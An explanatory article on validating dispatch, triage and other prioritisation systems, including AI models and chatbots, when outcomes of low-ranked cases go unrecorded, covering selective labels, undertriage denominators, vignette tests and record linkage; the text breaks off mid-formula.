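# Validating AI prioritisation systems when the outcomes of deprioritised cases go unobserved

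## What goes unseen when cases are ranked?

A prioritisation system is a protocol or model that ranks cases, or sorts them into urgency levels, when an organisation cannot handle them all at once. Ambulance services and emergency departments have long used written protocols for this, and machine learning models now do part of the work. Validating a system means checking its rankings against what the cases turned out to need. This is fairly easy for high-ranked cases, because someone soon examines them. Deprioritised cases, those ranked near the bottom, get a late response, a smaller one or none at all, so there is often no record that would reveal a mistaken low ranking.

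### One control room

The Swedish regions of Uppsala and Västmanland have about half a million people and 32 ambulances at peak hours. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the regions allocate these ambulances. In each dispatch centre, two or three nurses take the calls and one dispatcher assigns the ambulances. A rule-based program structures the nurse's questions and produces a priority: 1A or 1B for an ambulance with lights and sirens, 2A or 2B for one without, or advice to seek care some other way. Dispatchers usually hold one ambulance back for the next priority 1 call, so shortages mainly affect priority 2 patients. Over the study period, the centres handled 51,782 adult priority 2 patients with complete call records, and 12,650 of them, about a quarter, waited more than half an hour for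 an ambulance to be dispatched. When one ambulance comes free and several patients are waiting, the dispatcher has to choose between them. Spangler and colleagues built a model that estimates each waiting patient's risk from the call record and marks the patient with the highest score.

Dispatchers elsewhere in Sweden call the queue the *väntrum*, or waiting room. Thirteen of them told Hill, Lederman and colleagues (2026) that they keep going back to the queue to check whether anyone's condition has changed. In *Stewarding scarce response capacity*, Hill and colleagues warn that without the staff and routines for these checks, queued patients may become "invisible" and deterioration may be noticed late.

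There is still little research on AI in emergency dispatch rooms. A scoping review, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, found five studies of AI support for dispatch decisions. Three developed and tested a model on past records, one compared a language model with experts on written scenarios, and one was a randomised trial.

The same gap appears wherever someone decides which cases get a closer look. A triage nurse in an emergency department gives each patient an urgency level, and some patients in the slow queue leave before a doctor examines them. A doctor orders a decisive test for some patients with chest pain and sends others home. Child protection staff "screen out" some referrals, meaning that they record them but do not investigate (*Sibyl*, 2021). Tax authorities accept most returns as filed; the IRS's *Compliance presence* reports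 that the US agency closed 497,621 audits in fiscal year 2025. A bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a judge who jails a defendant until trial never learns whether that person would have returned to court.

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues, gave the problem its usual name, using the bail case as an example. In machine learning, a "label" is a recorded outcome, and labels are selective when past decisions determined whose outcomes were recorded.

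### Four ways an outcome goes missing

Some deprioritised cases are never attended. US child protection agencies received an estimated 4.365 million referrals in fiscal year 2024 and screened in 47.1% of them, down from 57.6% in 2017, according to federal figures in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child maltreatment 2024 did abuse and neglect really decline* (2026). More than half of all referrals now lead to no investigation. The size of that group is partly estimated, because some states do not report how many referrals they screen out and the federal Children's Bureau estimates the missing numbers. The nearest equivalent in ambulance dispatch is the caller whom a nurse advises to find care without an ambulance.

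More often in ambulance work, a crew does attend, but late. Crews take vital signs, such as pulse, breathing and temperature, when they arrive. Among the queued patients in the trial that Spangler and colleagues ran, the median time to dispatch was 45 minutes, not counting the drive. In that time a patient who fainted may have recovered, and a patient with an infection may have become dangerously ill. The crew's measurements are accurate, but they reflect both the patient's state at the time of the call and any change during the wait.

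A professional may also see a patient promptly but leave the diagnosis unsettled because nobody orders the test that would settle it. For example, definitive confirmation of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden fall in the blood supply to the heart, requires catheterisation, in which doctors thread a tube into the heart's arteries to look for blockages. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, analysed emergency department data from an urban teaching hospital where 2,157 patients had catheterisation within ten days and 42,671 had neither that nor a stress test. Of the catheterised visits, 32.7% led to a stent or bypass surgery. No such figure can be calculated for the untested patients. A major cardiovascular event followed within 30 days of 12.7% of their visits, though such events have other causes besides a missed coronary syndrome.

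Finally, a different organisation may hold the outcome data. Spangler and colleagues could not gather full hospital outcomes at their second site, for technical reasons, so they left that site out of one analysis. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, had no data on services paid for by Medicaid, the US public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. This gap is usually the easiest to close, provided both organisations can identify the same person. The Swedish trial included only patients whose personal identity number the dispatch centre had collected, which makes matching feasible but leaves out callers who could not give one.

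Only some unseen outcomes can be recovered later. Matching records can reveal an outcome years afterwards, and an untested patient or a screened-out child can still get a test or a visit if somebody funds it soon enough. But if an ambulance arrives at three, nobody can then establish the caller's condition at five past two.

### Need, and harm from waiting

Whether a deprioritised case had need and whether waiting caused harm are separate questions. A case had need if it required an urgent response when it was ranked. Waiting caused harm if the outcome was worse than it would have been with a quick response. A man with a heart attack who waits fifty minutes and recovers fully had need but, as far as anyone can tell, came to no harm from waiting. A woman with a minor injury may be correctly ranked low and still come to harm if she waits six hours on a cold floor.

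Statisticians define the harm from waiting as the difference between two potential outcomes for the same caller: Y(fast) if the response is fast and Y(slow) if it is slow. Only one of these ever happens, so the harm to an individual caller can't be observed, even with complete follow-up. Researchers can estimate it only as an average over groups, most reliably by assigning the response at random. By contrast, a good enough examination at the right moment would establish each caller's need.

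The distinction also affects what counts as a good ranking. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, contrast choosing people by their risk if nobody intervenes with choosing them by how much the intervention would change. An ambulance service that ranks by risk sends the free vehicle to the sickest patient, while one that ranks by effect sends it to the patient who would benefit most from a faster response, who may be someone else. Liu and colleagues see good reasons for serving the neediest first, because this fits common intuitions about what people deserve, but they want institutions to make the choice openly.

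A quick response can also hide the need for it. If an ambulance crew prevents a cardiac arrest, the record shows no arrest, and an analyst who counts arrests will score the high ranking as an error. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats this effect of decisions on outcomes as separate from selective labels, and a dataset can easily have both problems.

### The notation

Most work on selective labels uses a few symbols, which appear here as Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2024), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, define them. X stands for the recorded features of a case: for a call, the caller's age, the main complaint, the answers to the nurse's questions. D is 1 if the case had follow-up, meaning any step that reveals its outcome, and 0 if it had none. Y* is the true outcome, here 1 if the case had need and 0 if it did not. The data contain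 only

Y = D × Y*

Y equals Y* when D is 1, and is 0 when D is 0, whatever the value of Y*. A zero in the outcome column can therefore mean either that a case was examined and found without need or that it was never examined. An analyst who ignores D counts every unexamined miss as a correct low ranking. Rank does not determine D, because a high-ranked caller may leave before the crew arrives and a low-ranked one may turn up in hospital the next day.

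Y* means different things in different settings. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes labels that exist for everyone but stay hidden from labels that exist only if the decision-maker accepts the case. A caller's need is the first kind. Loan default is the second. A refused applicant has no loan to default on, so Y* has to mean whether the applicant would have defaulted if given one.

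| Setting | D = 1 when | Y* = 1 when | Cases with no outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance dispatch | a crew attends in time, or hospital records match | the caller needed an urgent response | calls judged less urgent |
| Testing for heart disease | a doctor orders the test | the patient has the disease | patients judged unlikely to have it |
| Child protection | the agency investigates | abuse or neglect took place | referrals judged not to warrant a visit |
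| Tax | the authority audits | the return is wrong | returns judged unremarkable |
| Loans | the bank lends | the applicant would default | applicants judged likely to default |
| Bail | the judge releases | the defendant would abscond or reoffend | defendants judged risky |

In the bottom two rows, outcomes are observed only for the people judged safe. Courts learn when they have mistakenly released a defendant, because failures to appear are recorded, but they don't learn when they have detained someone who would have come back. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls the same problem from consulting work for a small-loans company. When the model was stricter than the loan officer, repayment data showed which of them was right, but when the model would have approved someone the officer had refused, there was no loan and so no repayment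 data.

Triage reverses the pattern in bail decisions, because the cases judged urgent are the ones whose outcomes are observed. Each lights-and-sirens visit to a minor case reveals overtriage, the ranking of a case above its need. Undertriage, the ranking of a case below its need, occurs among the calls with the least follow-up. A method borrowed from the bail literature therefore has to be reversed before it is applied to triage.

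Two further conditions matter in nearly every method. The first concerns unrecorded factors, which influenced both the decision and the outcome but are absent from X. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a decision-maker such as a judge may have seen more than the algorithm's data contain. A Swedish dispatcher interviewed by Hill and colleagues objected to automatic dispatch for psychiatric emergencies, suicide risk and assault, where someone may need to listen. What a dispatcher hears in a caller's voice is seldom recorded, so two callers with identical X, only one of whom got a prompt visit, may well differ in need.

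The other condition is overlap, which means that every kind of case must have had some chance of follow-up. If a protocol never sends anyone to a certain type of call, the data contain nothing about that type. Following up some cases at random restores overlap. The US tax authority examines a random sample of returns line by line, and *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) could train and test models on 71,900 of those audits instead of relying on the 791,900 audits from 2014 that the agency had selected on suspicion.

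### Measures of accuracy, and 10,000 invented calls

Suppose an ambulance service takes 10,000 calls, 1,000 of them from people in need. Its prioritisation system ranks 2,000 calls high, including 800 of the calls from people in need.

| | Need | No need | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked high | 800 | 1,200 | 2,000 |
| Ranked low | 200 | 7,800 | 8,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with need that the system ranks high, here 800 of 1,000, or 80%. The remaining 20% is the miss rate. Specificity is the share of cases without need that the system ranks low, here 7,800 of 9,000, or 87%. Both measures group cases by actual need, then count how many in each group the system ranked high or low.

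Predictive values are calculated separately for high-ranked and low-ranked cases. The positive predictive value is the share of high-ranked cases that had need, 800 of 2,000 or 40%. The other 60% is overtriage as studies usually report it. The negative predictive value is the share of low-ranked cases without need, 7,800 of 8,000 or 97.5%, which leaves a low-priority need rate of 2.5%. The 200 callers behind that rate are also 20% of all callers with need. Published undertriage rates sometimes use the 20% and sometimes the more reassuring 2.5%.

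All of these figures require a reference standard, a later judgement or measurement used as a proxy for actual need. *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* used an injury severity score above 15. Of the patients who met this standard, 85% had received high priority, so the miss rate was 15%.

Many models give each case a score instead of one of two levels, and researchers tend to report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with need scores higher than a randomly chosen case without need, counting ties as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, a random one averages 0.5, and anything below 0.5 is worse than chance. The two-level ranking above has an AUROC of 0.83.

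That can happen to a model that looked sound on the cases with outcomes. Schubert and colleagues trained three models on heart tracings to predict who would get a stent or bypass. The AUROCs ranged from 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients, but from 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients, for whom the outcome was major cardiovascular events within 30 days. The outcomes differ, so the size of the drop means little, but it is disturbing that untested patients with higher scores tended to have fewer events.

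The full table of calls is available only because the calls are invented. Suppose the service learns the outcomes of 90% of its high-ranked calls and 10% of its low-ranked ones. It then has 1,800 outcomes from the top group, 800 from the bottom, and none for the other 7,400 calls. If follow-up within each group is unrelated to need, the service will find 720 of the 800 urgent calls it ranked high but only 20 of the 200 it missed. Calculations from the known outcomes alone will therefore overstate the system's sensitivity and understate its specificity. In practice, follow-up is rarely unrelated to need. Some callers get worse and ring again or arrive at hospital, which reveals more of the misses, while others die at home or recover without the service finding out.

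The other 180 missed callers are among the 7,200 low-ranked calls with no recorded outcome, and a small difference in the rate of need there can change the miss rate substantially. If 3.5% of low-ranked calls had been urgent instead of 2.5%, the service would have missed 280 of 1,080 urgent calls, or 26%, but its records would contain only eight more cases of need.

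## What does an undertriage rate measure?

Published undertriage rates for ambulance dispatchers, hospital trauma teams and chatbots range from 3% to 85%. Some of that spread reflects real differences in accuracy. Much of the rest depends on which cases the researchers included in the denominator and whose judgement of need they treated as correct.

### How a protocol ranks a call

Most ambulance services that use a protocol have one of two kinds. In the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS), found mainly in North America and the UK, the call-taker picks the main complaint and reads out scripted questions, and the answers lead to a code at one of six levels. OMEGA is for callers who may not need an ambulance, and ECHO is for patients in immediate danger, such as someone who has stopped breathing. ALPHA, BRAVO, CHARLIE and DELTA lie between them in roughly rising order of urgency. Each service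 decides which vehicle to send for a given code and how fast. Finland's system is stricter still. *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers* (Salminen, Kaartinen and colleagues, 2023) explains that the dispatcher works through the questions and software generates the priority.

Criteria-based dispatch, common in the Nordic countries and parts of Switzerland, leaves more to the call-taker. *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* (Dami, Golay and colleagues, 2015) describes how it works in the Swiss canton of Vaud. Nurses and paramedics with at least five years' field experience choose a keyword from a list. They must ask about consciousness and breathing, but otherwise choose their own questions. An ambulance leaves at once with lights and sirens for priority 1, at once without them for priority 2, and later for priority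 3. In 2011 the dispatchers filed 60% of missions under the keyword "undefined problem". Any study of real calls therefore tests a protocol together with the people who use it.

### The same errors, three denominators

To validate a protocol, researchers match each call's priority to a reference standard, split both into high and low, and count the four combinations. Dami and colleagues used the NACA score, a severity scale from 0 to 7 that Swiss crews have to record after every mission. They counted a score of 4 or more as high need. A score of 4 means the patient's vital signs could deteriorate, and a score of 7 means the injury or illness is fatal. They could use 27,886 of the canton's 29,008 primary missions in 2011.

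| | NACA 4–7 (need) | NACA 0–3 (no need) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights and sirens | 3,416 | 12,333 | 15,749 |
| No lights and sirens | 561 | 11,576 | 12,137 |
| Total | 3,977 | 23,909 | 27,886 |

Of the 3,977 patients with need, 3,416 got lights and sirens, a sensitivity of 86%. The other 561 did not, a miss rate of 14%. Dami and colleagues published an undertriage rate of 4.6% because they divided the same 561 patients by the 12,137 missions without lights and sirens, which gives the low-priority need rate. Both calculations are right. A seriously ill caller in Vaud had a 14% chance of getting an ambulance without sirens, and a crew that set off without sirens had a 4.6% chance of finding a seriously ill patient. Dispatch has no agreed target for undertriage. For trauma patients whom crews assess in the field, the American College of Surgeons recommends 5–10%, which Vaud would meet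 with the 4.6% rate but not with the 14% rate.

Overtriage rates have the same ambiguity. The published rate is 78%, because 12,333 of the 15,749 missions with lights and sirens went to patients without need. Dividing those 12,333 by all 23,909 patients without need gives 52%. Some researchers deliberately use a different denominator for each error. *Efficacy of a two-tiered trauma team activation protocol*, from a Norwegian trauma centre, calculates undertriage among patients with major injuries but overtriage among patients who got a trauma team. The hospital treats about 3,400 people a year with only minor injuries, and hardly anyone would consider them for a trauma team. Counting them all as correct low rankings would make the overtriage rate look very low.

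The low-priority need rate also falls when more people call about minor problems. In the 10,000-call example, the miss rate is 20% and the low-priority need rate is 2.5%. If there are another 9,000 calls without need, and the system sorts them as well as it sorted the first 9,000, the low-ranked group grows from 8,000 to 15,800 but still contains 200 people in need. The low-priority need rate drops to 1.3%, although the miss rate stays at 20% and the people in need are no better off.

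In general, if p is the share of calls with need,

low-priority need rate = (1 − sensitivity) × p / [(1 − sensitivity) × p + specificity × (1 − p)]

*Symptom-Based Dispatching in an Emergency Medical Communication Centre* (Larribau, Chappuis and colleagues, 2020) analysed 148,979 assessments in Geneva. Of the patients assessed, 21% were in need, and the dispatchers' sensitivity was 87.5% and their specificity 47.3%. The formula gives an undertriage rate of 6.6%, matching the published figure. In Perth, Australia, only 3.3% of ambulance patients met that study's definition of need. If the share in Geneva had been the same as in Perth, dispatchers with the same sensitivity and specificity would have had an undertriage rate of 0.9%. Larribau and colleagues conclude that nobody can interpret undertriage or overtriage rates without knowing how common need was.

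Trauma studies provide the most extreme cases. In *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation* of Swedish rules for calling a hospital trauma team, 50 severely injured patients did not get a full team under the old criteria. They were 4.8% of the 1,037 patients without a full team and 53.8% of the 93 patients with severe injuries. In *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway*, the miss rate was 15%, but 47% of the low-priority patients counted (156 of 331) needed a fast response. The second rate is so high because the researchers drew their patients from a trauma registry, which takes patients who got a trauma team or had fairly serious injuries. Most people who were correctly ranked low never entered it. The researchers also left the 725 patients with moderate injuries out of both rates, since it is hard to say whether they needed a fast response.

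Other researchers divide the number of undertriaged calls by all calls. *A registry-based observational study comparing emergency calls assessed by emergency medical dispatchers* (Torlén Wennlund, Kurland and colleagues, 2022) reports that Swedish dispatchers working without a nurse's support undertriaged 22.9% of 22,345 calls. The study has three priority levels, so this figure includes some cases of middling urgency that dispatchers gave the lowest priority. But of the patients whom crews placed in the two most urgent categories, dispatchers assigned 45% a priority below the top level.

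| Study | Miss rate | Low-priority need rate | Published as undertriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dami and colleagues | 14% | 4.6% | 4.6% |
| Larribau and colleagues | 12.5% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Salminen and colleagues | 15.5% | 3% | 3% |
| *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* | 15% | 47% | 15% |
| Torlén Wennlund and colleagues | 45% | 35% | 22.9% |

The published rates in the first four rows differ fivefold, but the miss rates are all between 12.5% and 15.5%. Some of this agreement may be coincidence, since the studies define need differently.

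### Who decides what a caller needed?

Dami and colleagues preferred the ambulance crew's score to a hospital's because the crew sees the patient first, before time and treatment have changed the patient's condition. But the crew knows which priority the dispatcher chose, and this can influence their judgement. In the Swedish study, crews could report "Same assessment as the dispatcher", and Torlén Wennlund and colleagues excluded the 3,237 calls where they did. Counting these calls as agreements would have lowered the undertriaged share of all calls from 23% to roughly 21%, but it is unknown how many of those crews had made their own assessment.

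The NACA score has faults. Crews record the patient's worst state at any point in the mission, so a collapse in the ambulance counts as a dispatcher's error. Other researchers have found the score partly subjective and not always reproducible. It also counts some sound decisions as misses. In 36 of the Vaud cases with need, a doctor at the scene had chosen not to ask for sirens, mostly because the patient was in palliative care. Crews don't always record a score, so Larribau and colleagues had to exclude 34,915 missions, 19% of those otherwise eligible.

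Crew scores also exist only for callers who were sent an ambulance. Vaud's dispatchers could pass callers with minor complaints to a nurse or an on-call doctor, and Dami and colleagues excluded those callers unless the doctor then ordered transport. The bottom row of their table therefore covers people who got an ambulance without sirens. Finding out what happened to callers who got no ambulance requires tracing them through hospital and death records.

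Vital signs depend less on opinion, but they miss some emergencies, since a patient having a stroke may have a normal pulse and breathing. The triage scale RETTS, which Swedish crews use, therefore combines vital signs with symptom flowcharts, which again require judgement.

A standard based on the treatments crews gave can still depend on the dispatcher's ranking, even though it seems more objective. Salminen and colleagues used treatments as part of their standard in Finland, where crews do not routinely record a severity score. They took the paramedic's rating first and then applied rules, some of which depend on the priority the dispatcher had already chosen. A death counted as urgent after a lights-and-sirens dispatch but as non-urgent after a low-priority one. Dispatchers often have a good reason to send a slower ambulance to a death, because the caller has made it clear that the person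 is already dead, but this rule means that no death after a low ranking can count as a miss. Similarly, an injection of adrenaline for an allergic reaction made a high-priority case urgent, but it made a low-priority case urgent only if the crew then left the patient at home. Rules like these lower the miss rate, including the published 15.5%.

A hospital diagnosis rests on scans and blood tests that ambulance crews cannot do. It suits studies of a single condition, such as those measuring the share of confirmed strokes that dispatchers recognised. Because these studies include only patients with the diagnosis, they can produce a miss rate but not a low-priority need rate. A diagnosis also describes what was wrong with the patient, which is not quite the same as how quickly they needed help. Hospital admissions and deaths are easier to count than diagnoses, but both depend on many things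 besides need.

### Eighteen studies and no common standard

Bohm and Kurland (2018), in *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, reviewed the 18 studies they found from between 2012 and May 2017. Using GRADE, a common scheme for rating medical evidence, they rated the quality of evidence as very low in 13 studies, low in four and moderate in one. Only one study was prospective, and the studies differed too much to pool. Bohm and Kurland wanted researchers to agree on what to report before trying to agree on how accurate dispatch should be.

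Five of the 18 studies looked at urgency in general, but they provide little evidence about which kind of protocol works better. The scripted MPDS in Perth had a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 49%, compared with 86% and 48% for criteria-based dispatch in Vaud. But the Perth study's reference standard was the paramedics' view of the patient as they left the scene, while the Vaud study used the patient's worst condition during the whole mission. The seven-point gap in sensitivity might be due to the protocols, the reference standards, or both.

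Bohm and Kurland's review mistakenly lists Perth's low-priority need rate, 0.47%, as its negative predictive value. A negative predictive value that low would mean that nearly every low-ranked patient there had need. The correct value, calculated from the sensitivity, the specificity and the 3.3% of patients with need, is 99.5%.

Newer studies are often larger, but they don't share a standard either. In Geneva the standard was the NACA score, in Finland a custom mixture, in Sweden the crews' RETTS category, and in Norway an injury score that hospitals work out afterwards.

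### Scripted calls

Researchers can avoid the problem of missing outcomes by using simulated cases. Torlén, Kurland and colleagues (2017), in *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy*, wrote 26 scripts based on recorded Swedish emergency calls and covering the six most common complaints. Actors used the scripts in phone calls to 53 call-takers. Each call-taker handled 13 calls with Medical Index, the criteria-based protocol used in most of Sweden, and 13 with RETTS-A, a prototype based on the ambulance crews' triage scale. Eight experts had agreed beforehand on the correct priority for every script under each protocol.

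Call-takers chose the correct priority in 55% of calls with Medical Index and 48% with RETTS-A. They undertriaged 6.3% of calls with Medical Index and 23.4% with RETTS-A. These undertriage rates are shares of all calls, so they can't be compared with Vaud's 4.6%. The miss rates for the most urgent level were 17% with Medical Index and 46% with RETTS-A.

Part of this gap comes from the number of levels. Medical Index has three and RETTS-A has four, with red and orange as the top two, so a call-taker who chose orange for a red case made an error that isn't possible in Medical Index. When Torlén and colleagues merged red and orange, accuracy with RETTS-A rose to 66%, compared with 55% for Medical Index, and its miss rate for the top level fell to 21%. The call-takers had also trained on Medical Index, but had never worked with RETTS-A and had prepared for it only with some reading and a half-hour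 briefing. The experiment is good evidence that a switch to RETTS-A would have gone badly in its first weeks, but much weaker evidence about which protocol is better.

Medical Index also did much better with actors than with the public, missing 17% of the most urgent cases in the simulation and 45% in the real calls that Torlén Wennlund and colleagues studied. Scripted callers have the relevant facts ready and give them when asked, while real callers may be frightened or in another room from the patient. But a panel judged the correct urgency in one study and ambulance crews judged it in the other, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of real callers alone.

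### Chatbots and written cases

Tests of language models usually leave out the phone call too and use a written case, or vignette. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports the best-known test of that year. In January, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues gave OpenAI's consumer health chatbot 60 vignettes, each in 16 versions that varied the patient's race and sex, a friend's reassurance and obstacles to getting care. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels, from staying at home to going to an emergency department now. Three physicians had independently chosen the correct level for each case, and they agreed closely. The chatbot undertriaged 51.6% of the emergencies.

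That figure is a miss rate from 64 answers to four vignettes. They cover only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), each written with and without test results. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. In a separate check on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the chatbot missed no emergencies in 128 answers. A different choice of emergencies for the vignettes could have produced almost any rate between zero and 90%.

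Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same vignettes to six other models and varied only the format. On the four emergency vignettes, the models undertriaged 17% of the time with the original exam-style prompt, 50% when the cases were rewritten in a patient's words and the models could answer freely, and 21% when the patient's wording was kept but the models had to answer with a single letter. All the undertriaged free-text answers advised being seen the same day, which was scored as the level below emergency care, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Many included a conditional instruction, such as going straight to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high, but each answer had to be scored as a single level.

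The physician who checked the scoring disagreed with some of the answers treated as correct, including the emergency label for the asthma patient. In 15 disputed cases, this physician's own choice fell within the accepted range only six times. The check relied on one physician and a small sample chosen for its difficulty. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also note that the models generated a new answer for each format, so they can't separate a change in the advice from a change in how it was scored. Their results make 51.6% a poor estimate of how often chatbots miss emergencies, but they don't show that the true rate is low.

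A chatbot can also ask a question before it gives advice, which the exam-style prompt forbade. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) made asking one of the possible correct answers. It rebuilt 500 cases from records of real consultations and revealed each patient's information in up to three steps. At each step, a model could ask for more information or recommend self-care, a routine appointment or urgent care. When asking was correct, 11 models given a short instruction to be brief and safe asked only 33.5% of the time. Their miss rates for urgent care ranged from 9.8% to 56.9%. GPT-5.5 had the lowest miss rate, but it also recommended professional care in 56.9% of the cases that did not yet justify it.

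You, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Native Probability Outputs for Clinical Triage*, reused the public cases to test five models. The best model recognised 10 of the 37 points where more information was needed, and another, Jev, recognised three. When prompted separately to judge whether it had enough information, Jev flagged 36 of the 37, but it also incorrectly flagged over half of the 98 points where it had enough.

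Hua and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to draft the cases and their labels and to classify the models' replies. A doctoral student in public health checked the cases that the software flagged, and a medical trainee reviewed those that needed clinical judgement. The cases also assume that patients reveal what they know when it matters. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that a good score does not establish clinical safety.

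Some tests also measure how large the errors are. *ELICITED (2026)*, which builds its cases from health records, reports the share of cases that a model ranks at least one level too low, at least two, and so on. The order of the models changes with the threshold, so the model with the fewest errors does not always make the smallest ones. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy (2026)* scores two systems on 10,030 encounters with the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent. At level 1, one system undertriaged 67% of patients and the other 85%. The first system's errors were nearly always by a single level, but the second put 45% of these patients two or more levels too low. Both tests treat the recorded triage level as correct, so the scores measure agreement with an earlier ranking. If the triage nurse underrated a patient, a model that made the same mistake would be scored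 as correct.

A model's stated confidence might help identify serious errors, but the evidence is mixed. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots (2026)*, the chatbots undertriaged 23 emergencies and reported high confidence every time, as they did in nearly all their answers. In *ELICITED*, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they put a patient from the top two triage levels into the bottom two.

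Vignette tests can't reproduce real frequencies either. Half of the 50 cases in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* needed emergency care, so the models' 89% should be compared with the 50% that a program would have scored by sending everyone to the emergency department. Even a miss rate from such a test depends on how difficult its emergencies are. A low-priority need rate would be meaningless, because it depends on how many minor complaints the test writers chose to include. The word "undertriage" also doesn't always mean a miss rate in this literature. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged 4.7% of all the respiratory questions but 8% of the high-risk ones.

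### Expert opinions on outcomes nobody saw

Experts can also judge real cases whose outcomes are missing. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients who were unresponsive after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, nobody could know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, mostly because doctors had withdrawn or limited life support, or because another fatal complication came first. Three to five clinicians had read a summary of each of these cases and estimated the patient's chance of regaining consciousness and leaving hospital alive had treatment continued. Shen and colleagues averaged these estimates, treated them as a record of expert belief, and kept them separate from the 1,068 known outcomes.

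Two of their neural networks ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.882 and 0.884. For the other patients, who made up more than half the total, the first network's predictions differed from the experts' average by a mean of 41 percentage points and the second's by five. A test using only known outcomes would have missed this difference.

The second network matched the experts more closely but predicted outcomes less accurately. Shen and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened, where lower is better. On patients with known outcomes, the first network scored 0.116 and the second 0.407, which is worse than the 0.25 that predicting 50% for everyone would score. The second network had learned to predict a poor recovery for almost everybody, including many patients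 who recovered.

The same method could work for deprioritised calls, since clinicians can listen to recordings of calls that nobody followed up. Their estimates would have the same weakness as in the cardiac arrest study. If clinicians share a mistaken belief about which patients are hopeless, their labels will reflect it, and a model trained on those labels will reproduce the error.

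## What happened to callers who got no ambulance or a late one?

In 2017, ambulance services in England received 11 million calls. Crews attended 38% of them without taking the patient to an emergency department, and another 10% ended with clinical advice over the phone. Coster, O'Cathain, Jacques and colleagues (2019) report these figures in *Outcomes for patients who contact the emergency ambulance service* and try to establish what happened to such patients next. Ambulance services seldom find out, but if a patient gets worse, a hospital or a register of deaths will often have a record that researchers can search for afterwards.

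### From a call to a hospital record

Record linkage joins the records that different organisations hold about the same person. Researchers begin with the dispatch centre's log, which includes more than patient contacts. *Using trigger tools to identify triage errors by ambulance dispatch nurses* (Spangler, Edmark and colleagues, 2020) covers four months of logs from two Swedish regions. A third of the 32,380 entries were stand-by requests, duplicates, misdirected calls and similar items. Nurses had directed 1,876 of the 21,779 patient contacts to non-emergency care, such as a taxi to a primary care clinic, a nursing advice line or self-care.

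Each call needs an identifier that also appears in the hospital's records. In Sweden, Denmark and Finland, this is a personal number that residents use across the health system. In England, *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage* (Marincowitz, Stone and colleagues, 2022) relied on NHS Digital, which held national health data. The researchers sent it the identifiers that Yorkshire's ambulance service had recorded for its callers. NHS Digital traced the people, looked up their hospital visits, critical care and deaths, and returned the data with a pseudonym for each person.

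Researchers also have to decide how long after the call to keep looking. In the Swedish data, 68% of the emergency department visits within a week took place in the first 24 hours, and 88% of those early visits concerned the problem the person had called about. Only 61% of visits in the last four days of the week concerned that problem. A longer window finds more outcomes, but also more that are unrelated to the call. Coster and colleagues found that 6.3% of the English patients whom crews had left at home were in hospital within three days, and 9.3% within seven.

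Registers don't always record the time of an event. In *EMS non-conveyance*, a Finnish study of patients whom crews left at the scene, the researchers assumed that the ambulance had come first whenever a clinic visit had no recorded time. A patient who saw a doctor in the morning and called an ambulance in the afternoon could therefore count as having needed more care after the crew left.

The last step is to separate callers whom the register holder identified and who had no hospital visit (D = 1) from callers nobody could identify (D = 0), because both can appear as empty cells in a spreadsheet.

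Even an identified caller with no hospital visit may have needed care, because people don't always go to hospital when they should. *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice* covers calls to England's line for less urgent problems. Call handlers advised 241,174 callers to go to an emergency department, and 68.6% went.

### Callers who only got advice

In six months of data from one English ambulance service, Coster and colleagues could link 43,108 of the 50,894 patients whom crews had discharged at the scene (85%), but only 2,514 of the 10,634 calls that ended in telephone advice (24%). Ambulance services record fewer details to match on for these callers, since the clinician on the phone may be talking to a neighbour instead of the patient.

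The report of 2.5% to 10.5% for hospital admissions within three days of telephone advice follows from this low match rate. A conference abstract from the same project, *Using a linked health dataset to identify what happens to patients*, explains that the researchers divided the admissions they found by two different totals. The percentages imply about 264 admissions. Dividing by the 2,514 traced calls gives 10.5%, and dividing by all 10,634 gives 2.5%. If a is the share of the 8,120 untraced callers who went into hospital, the true rate is

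(264 + a × 8,120) / 10,634

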